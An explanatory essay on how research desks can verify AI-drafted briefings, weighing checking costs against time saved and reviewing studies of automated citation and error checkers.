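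A desk that checks only risky statements can't estimate its overall error rate from those checks. Suppose 200 of 1,000 statements are risky and 20% of them are wrong, while 1.25% of the other 800 are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%, but an analyst who checked only the risky statements would report 20%. If she corrected all 40 errors she found and assumed the other statements were right, she would miss ten errors. The desk can avoid this by also checking a few randomly chosen statements in each briefing and recording those results separately.

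The estimate also applies only to the tool and the kind of task that the desk sampled. If the vendor changes the model, or the desk starts using the tool for regulatory questions instead of company briefings, the old rate may no longer hold.

Some research teams already sample AI decisions in this way. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI-written code, Claude Opus 5.5 screened the titles and abstracts. An engineer who could not see its decisions then screened a random sample of 322 records. The model had wrongly excluded two of the 53 records the engineer included, or 3.8%. With so few relevant records in the sample, the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 13%.

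Rereading some of the discarded records can find ones that were wrongly discarded, even if the sample isn't random, but it doesn't give an error rate. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes 209 records that each of four rounds of screening had discarded. A later run with another model picked out 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 and decided that two should have gone forward to full-text review.

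Sampling can also reveal omissions if the task has a definite list of places where something could be missing. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) describes a system that extracts disclosures from company filings. The researchers had a language model audit samples of the extracted records, which showed how many were valid but not how many disclosures the system had missed. To assess the misses, they separately checked cases in which the system had returned nothing. A research desk could do the same with a standard question, such as whether a company depends on one large customer, by reading some of the annual reports in which the tool found no such customer.

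## The cost of checking and the use of software to do it

Research desks adopt AI largely to save time, and checking uses up some of what they save. AI saves time on a task only if:

drafting + checking + repair + cost of missed errors < doing the work by hand

A desk has to measure the harm from missed errors in minutes, like everything else, so it must decide how many minutes of work it would do to avoid one. People also make mistakes when they work by hand, so only the errors beyond those count. If the checked AI version has fewer errors than one made by hand, the difference counts as minutes saved.

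Suppose the forty-statement briefing takes an analyst 480 minutes by hand. If an AI tool drafts it in 10 minutes and she checks each statement in 6, the total is 250 minutes, a saving of 230. She would save no time if each check took just under 12 minutes.

The 250 minutes don't include a search for what the draft leaves out. An analyst who works by hand reads widely on the subject and may come across the packaging division's dependence on one customer without looking for it. If an analyst checking the draft spends 180 minutes on her own search for omissions, the saving falls to 50 minutes. Correcting the errors could use up the rest, since she might need half an hour to replace the nonexistent market report with a real source and another 20 minutes to work out what the growth rate really shows.

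Missed errors could count further against using AI. If one extra error gets through in every ten AI-assisted briefings, and each takes the desk ten hours to put right with the client, that adds an average of 60 minutes per briefing, and the desk would do better to work by hand. These figures are invented, but a desk could replace them with its own by timing a few briefings done with and without AI.

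### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that for lawyers the net value of AI is often negligible. The argument has five premises:

1. A language model reproduces patterns in text and has no structural link to the facts.
2. Users can't see how it reached an answer, so they can't judge the answer by its reasoning.
3. Lawyers must stand by the accuracy of everything they produce, so they must verify everything the model produces.
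4. The net value of AI is the gain in efficiency minus the cost of verifying the output manually.
5. Any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to verify.

If all five hold, a faster tool doesn't help much, because the amount of checking grows with the tool's speed. Yuvaraj (2025) calls this a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, which is fair because the argument rests on lawyers' duties and known failures of AI, not on measurements of how long lawyers spend checking.

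The fourth premise is sound and restates the calculation above. The second matters less than it seems because an analyst can check a revenue figure in the annual report without knowing how the tool found it. The third is stricter than the American Bar Association's Opinion 512, which lets lawyers adjust their checking to the tool and the task.

The argument depends most on its fifth premise, which is also its weakest. The time needed to check a briefing depends on how many statements it contains and how hard they are to look up, not on how long the briefing would have taken by hand. If the analyst would have needed 960 minutes instead of 480, the AI would save her far more time, but she would still have forty statements to check at six minutes each. Yuvaraj defends the premise by arguing that mistakes cost clients more as lawyers trust AI more. That is a good reason to check carefully, but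 it doesn't show that careful checking takes as much time as the AI saves.

LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates the paradox with a research task that would take a lawyer ten hours. The AI's answer has 25 case citations, and the lawyer "could very well spend the eight hours, if not more" confirming that each case exists and supports the point. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, which is plausible for long judgments, but the lawyer would still save nearly two hours. The saving disappears only if checking takes more than 24 minutes per citation.

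A practitioner's reply, Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), objects that the argument has no time-and-motion data behind it. It adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a draft of "say 60% quality" is faster than writing from a blank page. The reply offers little data of its own, but its point about existing checks is a good one, because only the additional checking counts against AI. If a partner would have spent an hour checking a junior's memo anyway, that hour should be counted both with and without AI.

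A reader who commented on the article replied that a lawyer may spend a long time searching for a case the AI invented. Textbooks and conventional databases rarely cause that problem. The reader added that lawyers must also check for what the AI has left out. These points show why checking AI output can take longer than checking a colleague's work, but not that it takes longer than doing the work oneself.

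There is better evidence for a weaker version of the paradox, in which checking takes more time as AI gets better at drafting. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. Newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases, which take longer to verify. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The last figure is a year old, and the requests resembled filings that had already caused trouble in court. But even if the error rate falls, more citations mean more checking, because someone has to look up every case to find the errors.

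### Measured time savings

Few measurements cover whole tasks, but most of those that do show that AI saves time. It saved a median of 41 minutes per study in the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. It saved over 1,000 hours in the comparison of reviews of the opioid archive, but nobody filtered the AI tool's selections in that comparison.

*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving measured in ordinary office work. Portugal had received about 80,000 claims for reimbursement of home energy improvements, averaging eleven documents each. Reviewers had to complete a checklist of more than 80 items per claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o read the invoices and certificates, and software compared the extracted data with the applicant's entries. It labelled matching items "No Verification Needed" and sent mismatches to a reviewer.

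In a test on 200 claims, Marques and colleagues counted 76% of the automated checks as needing no human follow-up, because they were either right or wrong in an obvious way, such as a misplaced digit. Somebody still has to look at a check to notice an obvious mistake. In a separate count, 88% of the outputs were accurate.

Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%. If checking these fields had been their whole job, dropping 76% of the checks would have more than quadrupled their productivity. Presumably they spent most of their time on other work, or kept checking fields that the software had cleared. The 20% figure compares productivity before and after the tool arrived, so practice could explain some of the gain. Appeals by applicants also fell, from 25.8% to 20.4%, which makes it less likely that reviewers had simply become careless.

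The reviewers' own estimates were higher than the measured gain. Some experienced reviewers estimated that they saved up to 40% of their time. A desk that asks its analysts how much time AI saves may therefore get an answer twice the real figure.

In all these tasks, the answer is much easier to check than to find. An analyst might take an hour to find which page of a 300-page report names the rival's largest customer, but if the tool gives the page number, she can confirm it in a minute. To check a statement that demand is strong, however, she has to read most of what she would have read to write it herself. The paradox describes that kind of work reasonably well, but it doesn't describe looking things up.

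### Busier teams

Jinfo's interviews suggest that information teams have not gained much free time. In Jinfo's *Six ways AI is reshaping workload, expectations and responsibility for information leaders* (2026), many teams report being busier than ever, and their stakeholders expect more work, faster and on a larger scale. Verification has become a major task, and experiments, training and tool configuration add to the workload. Jinfo says some routine checks may move to junior staff or AI-assisted workflows, and it warns managers that with AI "immediate capacity gains are rare".

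A team can be busier even though AI saves time on every briefing. If each briefing takes 250 minutes instead of 480 and clients ask for twice as many, the team works slightly longer than before and delivers twice as much. Interviews about workload can't show whether a team is busier because it produces more briefings or because each one takes longer.

The time people spend correcting AI output also doesn't show whether AI saves time overall. In the trade press, Hale (2026), in *Workers are spending hours every week 'botsitting'*, reports that workers spend hours every week supervising AI, and Cawley (2026), in *Workers are spending more time correcting AI-generated content than doing actual work*, reports that they spend more time correcting its output than on their actual work. In the example, the analyst spends 240 of her 250 minutes checking and still finishes almost four hours early.

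### Unchecked work passed to colleagues

AI can also save one person time by giving someone else more work. The strategy director may generate a summary of the rival in five minutes and ask the desk to confirm it, which takes the desk an afternoon. The company may lose time overall. Courts have the same problem. Liu and colleagues point out that when lawyers don't verify their citations, the other side, law clerks and judges have to do it.

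Researchers define "workslop", a popular term in offices, as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work" but doesn't advance the task (MacLellan, 2025). Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complains of "slop grenades" that shift work to coworkers (Southern, 2026).

The main figures on workslop come from BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, and Stanford University's Social Media Lab. They surveyed full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,150 in one account and 1,004 in another. In the smaller sample, 40% believed they had received workslop in the previous month, and respondents estimated that it made up 15.4% of the work they received. Managers reported it more often than other staff (54% against 38.5%). UNLEASH (2025) reports that 53% admitted some of the work they sent might be workslop.

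Recipients said they spent nearly two hours on each instance. AB magazine, a publication for accountants, reports that this was only about 20 minutes more than they would have spent if the sender had not used AI. It also gives a cost of $186 per employee per month, or over $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people. These two figures are consistent only if about four in ten employees bear the cost, since $186 a month for all 10,000 comes to about $22 million a year. If only 20 of every 120 minutes are due to AI, the extra cost is nearer $1.5 million a year, before subtracting any time the senders saved.

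All of this is self-reported, and recipients were often guessing that a colleague had used AI. People also sent each other padded memos before 2022, so AI may not be the cause of all the padding. The survey is good evidence that many workers feel they are cleaning up after someone else's AI use, but it doesn't reliably measure how much time their employers lose.

The practical difficulty for a research desk is that only the sender knows which statements she has checked. If the director's summary came with a note saying she had opened only the annual report, the analyst could save several minutes. Without a note, the analyst has to start from the beginning.

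### Checking whether a citation exists

If checking is what makes AI expensive, software could do some of it. Software can test whether a citation exists by looking it up in a database. This is most reliable when the database is complete, since a missing entry then means that the source isn't real. Canada's CanLII, a free collection of judgments from all the country's courts, is close to complete. The United States has no equivalent. Liu and colleagues explain that the federal courts' own system charges by the page, commercial providers may bill up to $100 per query, and the free service CourtListener has gaps.

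Liu and colleagues tested what AI agents can do under these conditions. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers didn't yet use generative AI, and planted errors in half of them. The errors included nonexistent cases, real citations attached to the wrong case name, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 statements that language models had written about cases. The agents could search CourtListener and the web.

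GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%) but raised far fewer false alarms, with 76.1% of its flags correct. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free copies of judgments often lack the official page numbering.

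Gaps in the database caused many of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as invented, while GPT-5 flagged 25% and confirmed many of the others in other sources. A research desk would have the same problem with subscription-only market reports, because an agent without a login can't distinguish them from reports that don't exist.

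The agents also found more than ten citation mistakes that lawyers had made in the original briefs, and that nobody had planted.

### Checking whether the cited page supports the claim

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking answers that cite particular pages of a document. The system splits an answer into claims, pairs each with its cited page, and checks each pair separately. One AI process reads the page's text and another examines an image of the page, because text extraction can lose a signature, a stamp or the layout of a table. Only the cited page counts as evidence. If it doesn't support the claim, the system searches the surrounding pages for one that does.

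The system then applies fixed rules. It keeps a claim if the cited page supports it, corrects the page number if a nearby page supports it instead, and removes the claim if neither does. When the text and the image give contradictory results, it keeps the claim and flags it.

Qian and colleagues tested the system on 928 claims about scanned letters, forms and reports, about two-thirds of which had faulty citations. It judged 93.7% correctly with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.0% with both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the same models were asked to check the citation in a single request, they scored between 81.8% and 88.4%, so the separate steps improved accuracy.

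Correction raised the share of sound citations from 34% to between 87% and 90% and kept about 92% of the correct claims. In the briefing, which has 38 correct statements, losing 8% would remove about three of them. Automatic removal can therefore replace an unsupported claim that a reader could have checked with an omission she can't see. A desk would do better to have the software flag such statements and let a person decide.

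The results can be converted into rough predictions for the briefing, assuming that the analyst spends six minutes on each flag.

| Checker | Wrong statements flagged (of 2) | Correct statements flagged (of 38) | Time to review flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 agent, legal citations | 1.7 | 15 | 101 minutes |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8, legal citations | 1.3 | 2.4 | 22 minutes |
| AtomCite with Gemini 3.1 Pro, cited pages | 1.9 | 3.6 | 33 minutes |

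These numbers are derived from the published scores, and for the legal agents they assume about three correct citations for every wrong one, as in the whole collection of excerpts. The rows aren't directly comparable, because AtomCite received the document while the legal agents had to find theirs. But they show how much harder it is to flag errors accurately when errors are rare. About 41% of the GPT-5 agent's flags were right in the test, but only about 10% would be right in the briefing, which has just two errors.

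AtomCite's high score also depends on its task, which is to check whether a page supports a claim. It would catch the briefing's wrong growth rate but not the later restatement.

### Checking whether figures add up

Ordinary software can do arithmetic without error. Given the rival's packaging revenue for both years, a formula will show every time that the briefing's growth rate is wrong. It is harder to extract the right numbers from the document and identify which calculation the sentence refers to.

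*Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find such mistakes unaided. Its benchmark, FinED-Bench, contains 973 mostly Chinese financial documents with 4,123 planted errors. Some are simple, such as an impossible date. Others require comparing distant parts of a document, as when growth is given as 10.9% in the opening but 5.7% in a later table.

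The best model, GPT-4o, had an overall F1 score of 48.3%, compared with 63.6% for people. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were correct. On errors that required reasoning, GPT-4o found 57% and people found 44%. But only 28% of GPT-4o's flags were correct, compared with 85% of people's. Scores fell with document length, from about 40% at 2,500 words to 17% at 50,000.

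GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other models in the test were weaker or about as old, so the scores are a poor guide to what a research desk could achieve now. GPT-4o also generated the errors, which might have made them easier for it to recognise.

An audit of AI reviewers of scientific manuscripts reported even lower rates. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 conference papers and had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when told to compare the abstract's numbers with the results and the text with the figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described them anyway.

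The audit didn't measure how many of the same errors human reviewers would find, and both models it tested were well behind the best available when it was published. Its most useful result is probably the effect of the instructions, because that doesn't depend on having a strong model. "Review this briefing" is a poor instruction for software, just as "please look this over" is for a colleague. AtomCite's approach of checking one claim against one page is more promising, though no experiment has compared it with a general request for review using the same documents and models.

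None of these studies used today's leading models. The models in the AtomCite test come closest, and the gap between them and GPT-4o is large enough that a desk should test a current tool on its own documents before ruling it out.

### AI review with people handling exceptions

If software can check every statement, people could look only at those it flags. With AtomCite's derived rates, the analyst would spend 33 minutes on the flagged statements instead of 240 on all forty. With 10 minutes for the draft and 180 for the search for omissions, the briefing would take 223 minutes. That would save 257 minutes, compared with 50 when the analyst checks every statement by hand.

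Software also checks the fortieth statement as thoroughly as the first, and it costs little. The Portuguese system took about 90 seconds and nine euro cents per claim. For a desk that only has time to open five of forty sources, an imperfect check of all forty could be a large improvement.

*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes, for law in particular, that a language model write an argument and a separate program with fixed rules verify it, with nothing released that fails. This would allow the use of an unreliable model, provided the verifier is reliable. Mathematicians already work this way with software that checks proofs. In a briefing, a program could check arithmetic, dates and whether sources exist in a closed collection. It is hard to see how it could check a claim of "strong demand", because someone would first have to define the phrase precisely enough for a program to test, and the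 program would miss any mistake in that definition every time.

The most serious objection is that an AI checker may make the same mistakes as the drafter. If the drafter gets two statements wrong in each briefing and the checker independently misses 5% of errors, about one briefing in ten will contain an undetected error. If the checker misreads the same table in the same way half the time, the average rises to one undetected error per briefing. The tests of multiple-choice questions showed that models do share errors, and Qian and colleagues cite evidence that language models favour text they wrote themselves. Using a model from another company may reduce the problem. Giving the checker different evidence, such as an image of the page when the drafter used only the text, probably helps more. Checking with a database lookup or a formula avoids the problem almost entirely.

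Yuvaraj also argues that automated checks don't remove the cost of verification, because the checkers may have the same flaws as the systems they check. That is true of checkers built on language models. But a desk still benefits if a checker reduces the cost of verification by more than it adds.

False alarms are a separate problem because they waste time and eventually reduce trust. Some of the Portuguese reviewers lost confidence in the tool after it made mistakes, even though most were minor errors or false alerts. If nine in ten flags are groundless, as they would be for the GPT-5 agent in the briefing, an analyst may well start to dismiss them unread. Dismissing the one correct flag would leave the desk worse off than if there had been no flag, because its records would show that the software had found the error.

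People may also stop exercising judgement when software has done the first pass. In a second Portuguese programme, GPT-4o summarised companies' funding applications for reviewers to edit. The similarity between its summaries and the reviewers' averaged 0.77 before they had the tool and 0.99 afterwards, on a scale where 1 is identical. Marques and colleagues see this as evidence of better standardisation, but it also means the reviewers changed almost nothing. The later figure comes from only 11 applications. Perhaps those summaries needed no changes, but nobody planted errors to test whether the reviewers would correct them.

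The last objection is that software can't be held responsible for its decisions. When a checklist item marked "No Verification Needed" turns out to be wrong, the reviewer can say she followed the procedure, and the developer can say the output was only a recommendation. Courts have avoided this problem by holding the person who signs a document responsible, whatever tool she used. A research desk could do something similar by naming the person who decides which checks the software may clear on its own. That person should have to show how often the software was wrong when people rechecked a sample.

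### The checks that remain for people

When software does part of the checking, reviewers spend most of the remaining time looking for omissions. In the exceptions example, this search takes 180 of the 223 minutes. A second tool can suggest what to look for, but none of the checkers tested here searches for material missing from the draft.

People also have to judge whether accurate statements support the conclusion the client will draw from them. A checker can confirm the growth rate, the restated revenue and the date of the acquisition separately, and still pass a paragraph from which the director will wrongly conclude that demand is rising. Software can partly check whether information is up to date, since commercial legal databases track whether later courts have overturned a decision. CourtListener doesn't track this, and no general service lists every restated figure in company accounts.

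A person has to decide what to do about each statement the software flags. This is usually harder than the average check because the software has already cleared the easy cases. Junior staff may therefore be the wrong people for this work, even though desks tend to give them the routine checking. The analyst should also check a few randomly chosen statements that the software cleared, so that the desk can estimate how often the software misses an error. Checking five per briefing would take her half an hour.
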